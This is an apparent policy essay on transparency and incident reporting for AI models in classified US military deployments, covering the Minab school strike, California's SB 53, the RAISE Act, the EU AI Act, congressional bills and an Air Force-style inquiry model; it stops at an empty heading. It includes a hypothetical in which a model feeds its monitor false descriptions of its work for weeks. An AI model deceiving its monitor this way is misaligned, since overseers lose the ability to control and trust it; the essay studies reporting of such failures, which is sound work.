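On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that draws on Claude and other AI tools. In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part. "I don't know what role Claude or any other AI had," he replied (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that Anthropic did not have access and did not know exactly how the military had used the models.

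The chief executive's ignorance matches the court evidence that Anthropic cannot read military prompts, and suggests that the Pentagon had not told him more than three months after the strike. Ignorance alone would not normally prove much, since a cleared employee might know something and be unable to tell him.

Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought a human had made the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Amodei may have been relying on the Pentagon's general practice, under which commanders approve targets. That practice is a reasonable basis for a guess about one strike but a poor one for telling the public that a customer complied with the policy. A lab without logs will often have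 no better evidence.

The cause of the strike is a separate, unresolved question. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and describes how reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a September Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. These accounts partly agree, since relying too heavily on AI is also a human error.

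Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not published them in late October. Bloomberg has also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even if it did, the recommendation may have come from another tool or an outdated database entry, with no contribution from Claude. Maven's logs might settle the matter, but Anthropic has no access to them.

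## Do AI transparency laws reach classified deployments?

Even if a lab never sees the military's prompts, it knows how it trained the model it delivers, which dangers it tested for and which safeguards it removed. Transparency laws for the most capable models require labs to publish some of this information. California's law has no general exemption for classified deployments, but four of its provisions could together let a lab publish very little about such a deployment. The EU's law excludes purely military AI. A bill in Congress would let a lab send its report to a federal official and keep it from the public, possibly forever.

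### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before deploying a model. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

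The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

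"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

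Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

Classified work hardly affects the framework, which describes a company's general methods. The transparency report conflicts more with secrecy because it covers a specific model that a customer may want to hide.

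### The four limits

A developer may redact text as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the original text for five years.

SB 53 lets a company redact facts that no official has classified, because the company itself makes the first judgement that national security requires a redaction. The attorney general could dispute that judgement, since the redaction must be "necessary". But the act does not require the company to send the state the unredacted original, and if the original is classified, state lawyers would have to hold clearances and have a need to know before they could read it.

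**Lawful federal activity.** The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A lab therefore does not have to assess or report the risk that the military will use its model to plan a lawful attack that kills more than 50 people.

Whether the exclusion applies is less clear if a model escapes human control during a lawful military operation. On a broad reading, it applies because the risk would not exist without the government's activity. On a narrow reading, it does not apply, because the escape is not itself a government activity, even though the operation is. The narrow reading seems better because the legislature listed escape from a "user" as a catastrophic risk without making an exception for government users, and it instructed courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. No court has yet chosen between the two readings.

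The exclusion was a late addition to the bill. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of mandatory independent audits. The analysis gives no separate reason for the exclusion.

**Federal contracts.** Under section 5(d), the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract that a frontier developer has signed with a federal body. A conflict over one duty therefore leaves the others in place. The act does not define "strictly", but it probably means that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act, so a contract that only makes publication awkward would not exempt the developer.

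Section 5(d) applies to the whole act, including the rules on incident reports and employee protection, and is not limited to classified contracts or national security.

**Preemption.** Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. This would be true without the clause because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. California could not force a lab to publish a document that federal law forbids it to disclose. The larger threat to SB 53 is a future federal law that overrides state transparency rules altogether, as two proposals in Congress would.

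### A model adapted for one classified customer

Suppose a large lab releases a model with a full system card. It then trains a copy to answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses to answer, and delivers that copy to one intelligence agency on a classified network. No court appears to have interpreted the relevant parts of SB 53, so the analysis below relies on the law's wording.

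The adapted copy is still a frontier model, because the act counts the computing power used for both the original training and the later adjustment. Delivering it is probably also a deployment, since the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition doesn't require public release or exempt government customers.

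It does have an exception for giving someone a model primarily to develop or evaluate it. This could matter for Pentagon work, since the July 2025 agreements with four labs were for prototypes. A lab could plausibly argue that a trial by a few military testers is an evaluation. The argument would be much weaker once analysts relied on the model for their daily work.

The hardest question is whether the copy is "substantially modified". SB 53 does not define the phrase and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. A lab could choose a test based only on new capabilities, so a model that gained none but refused fewer requests might not qualify. That would be a poor test here, because refusals are one of the main safeguards against a model helping someone build a weapon. But the act sets no minimum standard, so the attorney general might struggle to show that the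 lab had broken the law.

The duty to report is weaker still if the lab only removes the filters around an unchanged model, because it has arguably modified the product and not the model. If it installs the same model that it sells to the public, it probably owes no new report at all. Google has described its Pentagon deal as access to its commercial models. If that is the whole arrangement, SB 53 may require nothing further from Google about it. The "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" in the disputed Pentagon contract would be much more likely to require a new report, if OpenAI ever built and delivered them.

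If the copy does count as substantially modified, the lab must publish a report by the day it delivers the model. Some of the basic facts in the report may be real secrets. Even a list of supported languages could be sensitive, because a model specially adapted for one regional dialect would suggest whom the agency is listening to. The lab could redact that entry and state that it did so for national security.

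The risk summaries would leave out the agency's own lawful use but should still cover some other risks. A rogue employee who used the model to plan a biological attack would not be engaged in lawful federal activity, and neither would a foreign spy who stole it. If the lab assessed those risks under its framework, it would have to summarise the results, subject to redaction.

Much then depends on what the contract provides.

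| Contract term | Probable effect under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about publication | The lab publishes the report and explains its redactions as far as it safely can |
| The lab may not disclose classified information | Much the same, because federal law already forbids the disclosure |
| The agency must approve any publication | The lab would have to ask, and a refusal would create the conflict |
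| The lab may not reveal that the deployment exists | The duty to publish falls away for this model |

The last term would have the most serious effect. The public can at least learn from a redacted report that a model exists and that the lab has withheld something. When section 5(d) removes the duty to publish, there is no document in which to describe a redaction. The lab also does not have to notify California that it is relying on the clause, so the attorney general might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

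Section 5(d) is limited in two ways. It covers contracts between a federal entity and a frontier developer, so on a literal reading it does not cover a lab that supplies the government through another company, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon first used Claude Gov on partners' platforms. Such a lab would have to rely on redaction or preemption instead. Also, the ban on misleading statements still applies unless the contract requires the lab to mislead, so a lab with a secret model should avoid claiming that it publishes a risk report for every model it deploys.

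### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It was amended in 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Because the two laws are so similar, New York will probably face the same uncertainty over modified models and lawful federal activity. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so officials might settle some questions that California leaves to each company. They could not make a lab publish classified information, because federal law would override state law in New York too.

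Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company carries out the work, and whether or not the system is secret. It reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. According to the act's recitals, which explain its articles, a company that supplies one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the act, although the act does not cover the armed forces' own use of that system. If an army later lends a military system to the police, the act applies to it, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. A lab therefore cannot exempt its public model by also selling it to a defence ministry, though it probably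 can exempt a separate version that only the ministry uses.

The wording of Article 2(3) leaves some doubt about whether its exclusion covers the labs. It refers to AI "systems", meaning finished products, whereas the duties that affect labs most apply to general-purpose "models", the technology underneath. A lab that supplied a bare model to a defence ministry would still have a good argument that the exclusion applies, since the same article protects the states' control over national security.

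The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the act's timetable allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. They require companies to give regulators much more information than they give the public. A provider must publish a summary of its training data, but the act itself doesn't require a public risk report like California's. The military exclusion therefore keeps considerable information from regulators, but less from the public.

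### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It copies much of SB 53, including the exclusion of lawful federal activity and the rule that developers must explain redactions and keep the originals for five years. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition would make it harder for a lab to treat the removal of safeguards as too minor to report.

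The draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reports a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's own transparency rules would expire after three years too.

In July its sponsors turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a provision for cases very like the example above. If a developer deploys a model under "confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security", it may defer the public report until it deploys that model without such obligations, but it must send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI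 Security by the time the confidential deployment begins.

This is better than section 5(d) in that at least one official outside the customer agency would receive the report, so a contract could not eliminate it. The official's legal duties would also help establish a need to know. But it is worse in that a lab could defer the whole report, including parts without secrets that SB 53's redaction rule would require it to publish. The deferral would never end if the lab never offered the model to anyone else. Releasing a similar public model might not end it either, since the lab could say that the military version is a different model.

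The Under Secretary would not be fully independent of the customer either. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, who therefore answers to the same president as the Pentagon.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any report that is not deferred, which neither SB 53 nor the June draft requires. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge redactions in the published version of the verifier's assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The licence would not include a security clearance, so a verifier might still be unable to see a classified file, but it would have to record any material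 limit on its access in its assessment, which would at least alert the government to the gap.

But the bill would also override state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute, SB 315, as the kind of law the preemption clause targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. A patchwork is a fair concern for ordinary commercial models. For classified models, however, preemption would replace a weak duty to inform the public with a stronger duty to inform the executive branch.

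Neither proposal had become law by mid-September 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). As of early September, LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

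### Are the exemptions too broad?

There are good reasons for some exemption. A state emergency office has neither the authority nor the expertise to supervise a war, and a state law controlling federal operations would probably be unconstitutional. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law on workers' compensation because it singled out federal contractors at a nuclear site. By letting federal contracts take precedence, California may have reduced the risk that a lawsuit over military AI would damage the rest of SB 53. Even a dull fact in a transparency report can also reveal something sensitive, as the example of the regional dialect shows.

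These reasons support the redaction rule better than they support section 5(d). The Supreme Court has often allowed states to apply neutral laws to federal contractors, and SB 53 treats a lab with military customers like any other lab. Section 5(e) already gives way wherever federal law requires it, so section 5(d) must add deference to contract terms that no federal law requires. An agency and a lab could agree to keep an entirely unclassified risk assessment private, and state law would no longer require the lab to publish it. The lab benefits from this exemption and helps write its terms, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a lab might have little power to refuse them.

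The exclusion of lawful federal activity has a different weakness. Whether an activity is lawful is often disputed, and outsiders can rarely judge this when the activity is secret. For example, the US government considers its agencies' purchases of bulk personal data lawful, but many critics do not. In practice, the lab would usually have to accept its customer's view of the law when deciding which risks to assess.

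California could narrow section 5(d) without exposing secrets. It could limit the clause to information that an agency has classified, or require a lab to tell the attorney general, in confidence, when a federal contract overrides one of its duties. The second change would not suit a contract whose existence is classified, since telling a state official who lacks a clearance would reveal classified information. Reporting to a cleared federal recipient, of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes, would work better for those contracts, though Congress could still require the lab to publish the unclassified parts.

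## Who is told when an AI system fails in a classified deployment?

California requires AI developers to report certain failures to a state office, but a lab may be unable to do so lawfully if the facts are classified. The federal government has reporting channels that can handle classified information, but it built them for leaks, hacking and accidents. A model that misbehaves without hurting anyone or losing any data may not fit any of them. Two proposals in Congress would make such behaviour reportable to the Pentagon, but neither would require anyone to warn the lab's other customers.

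### California's incident reports

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report every "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
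- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a model escapes control and causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers an event in which nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. According to *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill then covered any deception of this kind outside a test, regardless of catastrophic risk, and any theft of weights, even if it injured no one. The conditions added since then spare labs from reporting trivial cases, but they also let each lab judge first how serious its model's deception was.

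A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers file through an online portal that is also open to the public, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

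The public will see very little of this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text of the section in the legal database Counsel Stack. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information, and nothing that would compromise national security or a developer's trade secrets.

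### When the facts are classified

The act's right to redact covers documents that a developer publishes, not incident reports. A lab could sometimes report an incident without needing to redact anything, because the required statement is so short. For example, it could report that a model supplied to a government customer had deceived the lab's monitoring on a certain date. That sentence might contain no secrets if the government has acknowledged the deployment. But an agency could classify the failure itself on the grounds that it is a vulnerability of a national security system.

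The lab could not then use the portal, which is on the public internet, or simply telephone the office. Some state emergency officials hold federal clearances, usually at the Secret level, under a 2010 executive order on sharing classified information with states. But a federal agency would still have to determine that they have a need to know, and it has little reason to do so for a fault in military software. Under section 5(d) of the act, a contract with the agency might also remove the duty to report.

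SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule no longer has to report to the state. A federal office able to receive classified information might therefore replace the state portal for classified incidents, although California would then learn nothing about them. A suitable federal rule is hard to find, however. No federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

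### What the federal government already requires

Companies with a facility clearance must report any loss or compromise of classified information to the Pentagon's industrial security agency. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts also gives companies 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects sensitive defence information on their systems. The clause defines an incident as an action taken through computer networks that compromises, or could harm, a system or the data in it. If a model copied secret files to an unapproved server, the lab would probably have to report it under one or both rules. But if the model only misled a monitor, the lab could reasonably say that there had been no break-in or leak.

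Congress has recently added to these duties, but mainly to protect AI from attackers, and a model can behave badly without being attacked. The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, required the Pentagon to write a cybersecurity policy for AI systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). It also ordered a security framework for AI contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

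Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, three senior officials normally approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group approves it again before it is used in operations. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must then notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though it may have a classified annex. The Pentagon must also report yearly, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

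Congress therefore learns what the Pentagon has permitted, but these provisions require no notice if a system malfunctions after approval. The directive also has little bearing on language models that summarise intelligence, because they are not weapons. In June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's policy on national security AI and put speed of adoption first, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so its requirements may be changing.

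The armed services also investigate mishaps, meaning unplanned events that injure people or damage property, and collect voluntary reports of hazards and near misses, mostly about aircraft, vehicles and workplaces. Strikes that kill civilians usually go to a separate command investigation, which the public may never see. According to the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, the committee's version of the 2027 NDAA would require reporting on the investigation into the Minab school strike, which suggests that existing rules do not give members the findings.

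Inspectors general can examine classified programmes, but no rule requires anyone to tell them that a model has failed. They depend on complaints and on their own choice of subjects. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, though Congress must then receive an explanation. Intelligence agencies must inform the congressional intelligence committees of any "significant intelligence failure". A faulty model could contribute to such a failure, but officials decide which failures are significant, and their report would be about the intelligence failure rather than the model.

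None of these channels has a separate reporting category for model misbehaviour. An official may still choose to report it, and some contracts may require it, but the released contracts are too heavily redacted to show whether they do.

### Proposals to make model behaviour reportable

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon-wide programme for AI incidents as part of the 2027 NDAA. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would count an AI system operating "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails" as an incident. Near misses, in which the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm, would also count. A model that deceived an approved monitor would usually be outside its guardrails, although the section does not mention deception by name.

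A designated official would receive the reports and decide whether each problem needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fix was in place before continuing to use the system. The official would also need a way to obtain logs and model information, which might give investigators evidence that a lab such as Anthropic cannot see. Each year from 2027 to 2031, Congress would receive an unclassified report on the number of incidents and the main trends, with a classified annex if necessary.

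The draft is weaker on who has to report. It orders the Secretary of Defense to require "prompt" reports but sets no deadline, and Wiley's lawyers found it unclear whether contractors would have to make them. Contractors could report voluntarily through a protected channel that handles classified material. The Pentagon could not punish them on the basis of a report "alone", but the lawyers warned that this may protect contractors less than they hope. That limit matters after the Anthropic dispute, and NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026). A lab that had made several embarrassing reports would want firmer protection than the draft gives it.

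Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies. The companies would have to report incidents including "deceptive behavior" and "evasion of safeguards". They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would pass each report to several of its offices, including the National Security Agency's AI security centre, and notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days of receiving it.

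An exception in her bill could remove much of the duty to report. Behaviour is reportable only if the company had not "previously disclosed" it to the Pentagon. A lab that had once warned officials that its models sometimes deceive monitors could argue that it need not report a later case, even a much worse one. The Pentagon could prevent this by distinguishing new incidents from known tendencies in the guidance that the bill requires.

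What will become law is uncertain. In July 2026, the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 NDAA both contained provisions on AI incident reporting within the Pentagon, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its own bill (BillTrack50, 2026). The two versions were still separate in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared them. The Pentagon could write a reporting duty into its contracts now, without waiting for Congress.

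Dixon and Frase (2024) made the wider case for reporting AI failures in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. They found no concerted US effort to document AI incidents and looked to other industries for models. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who would make reports mandatory for the gravest events and voluntary for near misses. She said the government typically learns of AI failures from the media, which is least likely to help when the failure is secret.

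*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Apollo Research, 2025) is the proposal best suited to classified work. It would legally require reports of incidents that could threaten national security, including loss of control of an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, modelled the scheme on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous fields. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle than it is in California because the reports would go to a government agency that could act on them. But the scheme aims to help the government respond to threats, and informing the public would require a further step.

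### One failure, followed through both routes

Suppose military analysts use a lab's model to sort intelligence reports on a Secret network, where the lab runs its own monitoring. A cleared engineer reads the logs and finds that the model has been giving the monitor false descriptions of its work for several weeks, so the monitor has approved tasks it should have stopped. No one was hurt, and no data left the network.

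If the details are classified, the engineer can tell the agency's programme manager and colleagues with the right access, but not the lab's uncleared managers or the uncleared lawyers who file its reports in California.

It is therefore unclear when the 15-day deadline would begin. Under SB 53, it runs from the moment the developer "discovers" the incident. American courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but they recognise an exception for facts that an employee has a duty to someone else to keep from the employer. A lab could argue that it has not discovered an incident until someone may lawfully tell its management about it.

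If the deadline begins, the lab has to decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Several weeks of successful deception probably do, because a model that can evade monitoring during dull work might also do so during dangerous work, for any customer. The lab could still point out that sorting documents is harmless and that the act excludes risks from lawful federal activity. California officials might never hear that argument, since the lab would decide in private.

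The answer would also change if the Pentagon ran the monitor, as it does with Claude Gov, because the category covers only deception of the developer. A model that deceived the military's monitor in the same way would fall outside the category.

| Route | Does the failure qualify? | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Possibly, as deception of the developer | The state office, within 15 days, if secrecy rules and the contract allow it |
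| Contractor security and cyber rules | Probably not, without a leak or a compromised system | No one automatically |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, because the model is not a weapon | No one |
| Mishap investigation | No, without injury or damage | No one, unless someone files a voluntary hazard report |
| Inspector general | Only if someone complains or the office is already investigating | The inspector general, with no deadline |
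| House draft | Very likely, as operation outside approved guardrails | A Pentagon official "promptly", then Congress in a yearly summary |
| Gillibrand's bill | Yes, if the risk is significant and the lab had not disclosed the behaviour | The Pentagon within 7 days, and two committees of Congress within 7 more |

Under current rules, the only people certain to know about a failure are the engineer and anyone the engineer chooses to tell or must tell under the contract.

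### Would the lab's other customers hear of it?

A military model usually shares much of its training with the commercial version. If the tendency to deceive monitors came from the shared training, the commercial version used by a bank or hospital could have the same flaw. None of the rules or bills above would require anyone to warn the bank or hospital.

California's office may forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act doesn't require it to notify customers. The official in the House draft could issue alerts. Under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon could share reports with other federal agencies. Contractors would have to tell the Pentagon about worrying behaviour in any model they develop, including one used in a bank's chatbot, but the bank would have no right to be told about a flaw found on a military network.

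The lab might still protect its customers without telling them. If the engineer can reproduce the deception with unclassified data, the training team can work on a fix for every version of the model. Customers would benefit once the new version arrived, but until then they would not know to check the old one's work more carefully. If the engineer can't reproduce it, or an agency decides that even the general description is secret, the training team may not know there is anything to fix.

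Governments have faced this problem with ordinary software. The US government uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a security flaw or keep it secret for spying. In 2020 the National Security Agency told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows, and Microsoft fixed it. The agency had reportedly kept an earlier Windows flaw secret for years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group leaked the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers that still lacked the fix, including some in British hospitals.

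A similar procedure for AI could give an agency a fixed period to approve an unclassified description of any flaw that commercial models may also have. The agency would often have good reason to agree, because a flaw such as a tendency to deceive monitors endangers the agency's own users and is less obviously useful for spying than a security hole in Windows. It might reasonably ask for a delay while the lab prepared a fix, since an enemy who knew of the flaw could exploit it. That argument supports a delay of weeks or months, and it weakens once the fix is ready.

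### The Air Force's two inquiries

The US Air Force has long had a way to learn confidentially from a failure while telling the public what happened. After its most serious accidents, such as a crash that kills someone or destroys an aircraft, it normally holds two investigations.

An Air Force safety investigation board works first, solely to prevent another accident. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including employees of the company that built the aircraft. The Air Force may not use their confidential statements to discipline anyone, and it does not make those statements or the board's analysis public. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act does not require the Air Force to release such statements. The rationale is that people admit mistakes more readily if nobody can use the admission against them.

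The safety board then passes its factual evidence, such as flight data and photographs of the wreckage, to an accident investigation board. The second board interviews witnesses again without promising confidentiality, and writes a report for the public and the families of the dead. The report normally gives an opinion on the cause. A statute bars courts from treating that opinion as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution over the crash, so investigators can be frank without deciding who must pay.

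The division would suit AI. A lab's engineers might speak more openly about a flawed training method if neither rivals nor courts could obtain their statements. The logs would serve as the flight recorder. The second report could omit the target, the unit and the analyst's question but still include the facts that other customers need: the model's name, the type of failure and whether the commercial version shares it.

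Deciding when to open an inquiry is harder. A model's deception is easier to hide than a crash because it leaves no wreckage, and opening inquiries only after deaths or heavy damage would miss the hypothetical failure above. The House draft's definition of an incident would be a better trigger because it includes near misses. Two full inquiries for every such incident would be too many, so the Pentagon could reserve them for incidents that need a department-wide response and use a short unclassified notice for the rest.

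Secrecy can also remove useful details from a public report. When an Air Force pilot died in a crash in Nevada in 2017, the service released his name and the location but refused to identify the aircraft because the information was classified. In an AI case, the equivalent detail would be the model's name, and without it a hospital could not tell whether it had the same model. An AI version of this reporting system would therefore need to presume that the model's name and the general type of failure can be released, and require a senior official to give written reasons for any exception.

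The courts' protection for confidential statements could probably extend to an AI safety inquiry that the military ran like an aircraft safety investigation, but Congress would have to extend the statute on opinions about the cause, which applies only to aircraft accidents. Congress would also have to consider who appoints the investigators. Air Force commanders appoint both boards, so the public already has to trust the service to investigate itself. For an AI failure, the Pentagon would be investigating its own use of a product whose maker depends on it for contracts, so at least one member should come from outside the Pentagon and the company.

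## What gets published after the government tests a model in secret?

Governments also test AI models before anything goes wrong, and labs can cite those tests as evidence that someone outside the company has checked their work. How much the public sees varies widely. The US government has published full score tables for a Chinese model, but outsiders know about an American model's tests on classified US systems only from one senator and one unnamed official.

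### Why the questions can be secret

To test whether a model could help build a weapon, an examiner must know which questions would matter to a weapon builder and what the right answers are. For nuclear weapons, and for some biological and cyber weapons, many of the people with that knowledge work for governments. Their questions could reveal which steps they think are hardest, or what they know about another country's programme. Their marking can reveal just as much. An official who tells a lab that its model has described a warhead component correctly has confirmed a secret, even if the model pieced the answer together from public sources.

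Some test questions stay private simply because a model that has seen them in training will score too well. Scale AI therefore held back the data for DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale still published overall results for about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds. Since scores can be published without the questions, keeping a score secret needs a separate justification, such as the risk that it would direct criminals to the most useful model.

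### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear secrets through a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government reads the law as applying no matter who produced the information.

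The government tested that reading in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had never held a security clearance, had worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The Energy Department wanted about a fifth of it removed, and the magazine refused.

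Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a local newspaper published a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. No higher court has decided whether the Constitution allows the born-secret rule to be applied to someone who never had access to government secrets.

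A lab that asked its own model to design a warhead would be in much the same position as Morland. If the answer was correct, the government could say that the model had produced Restricted Data on a server that uncleared staff can read. The lab might not know whether the answer was correct. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can bring ten years in prison. A court might well rule that the law does not cover a chatbot's output, but few companies would want to risk prosecution to find out.

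### Anthropic's nuclear tests

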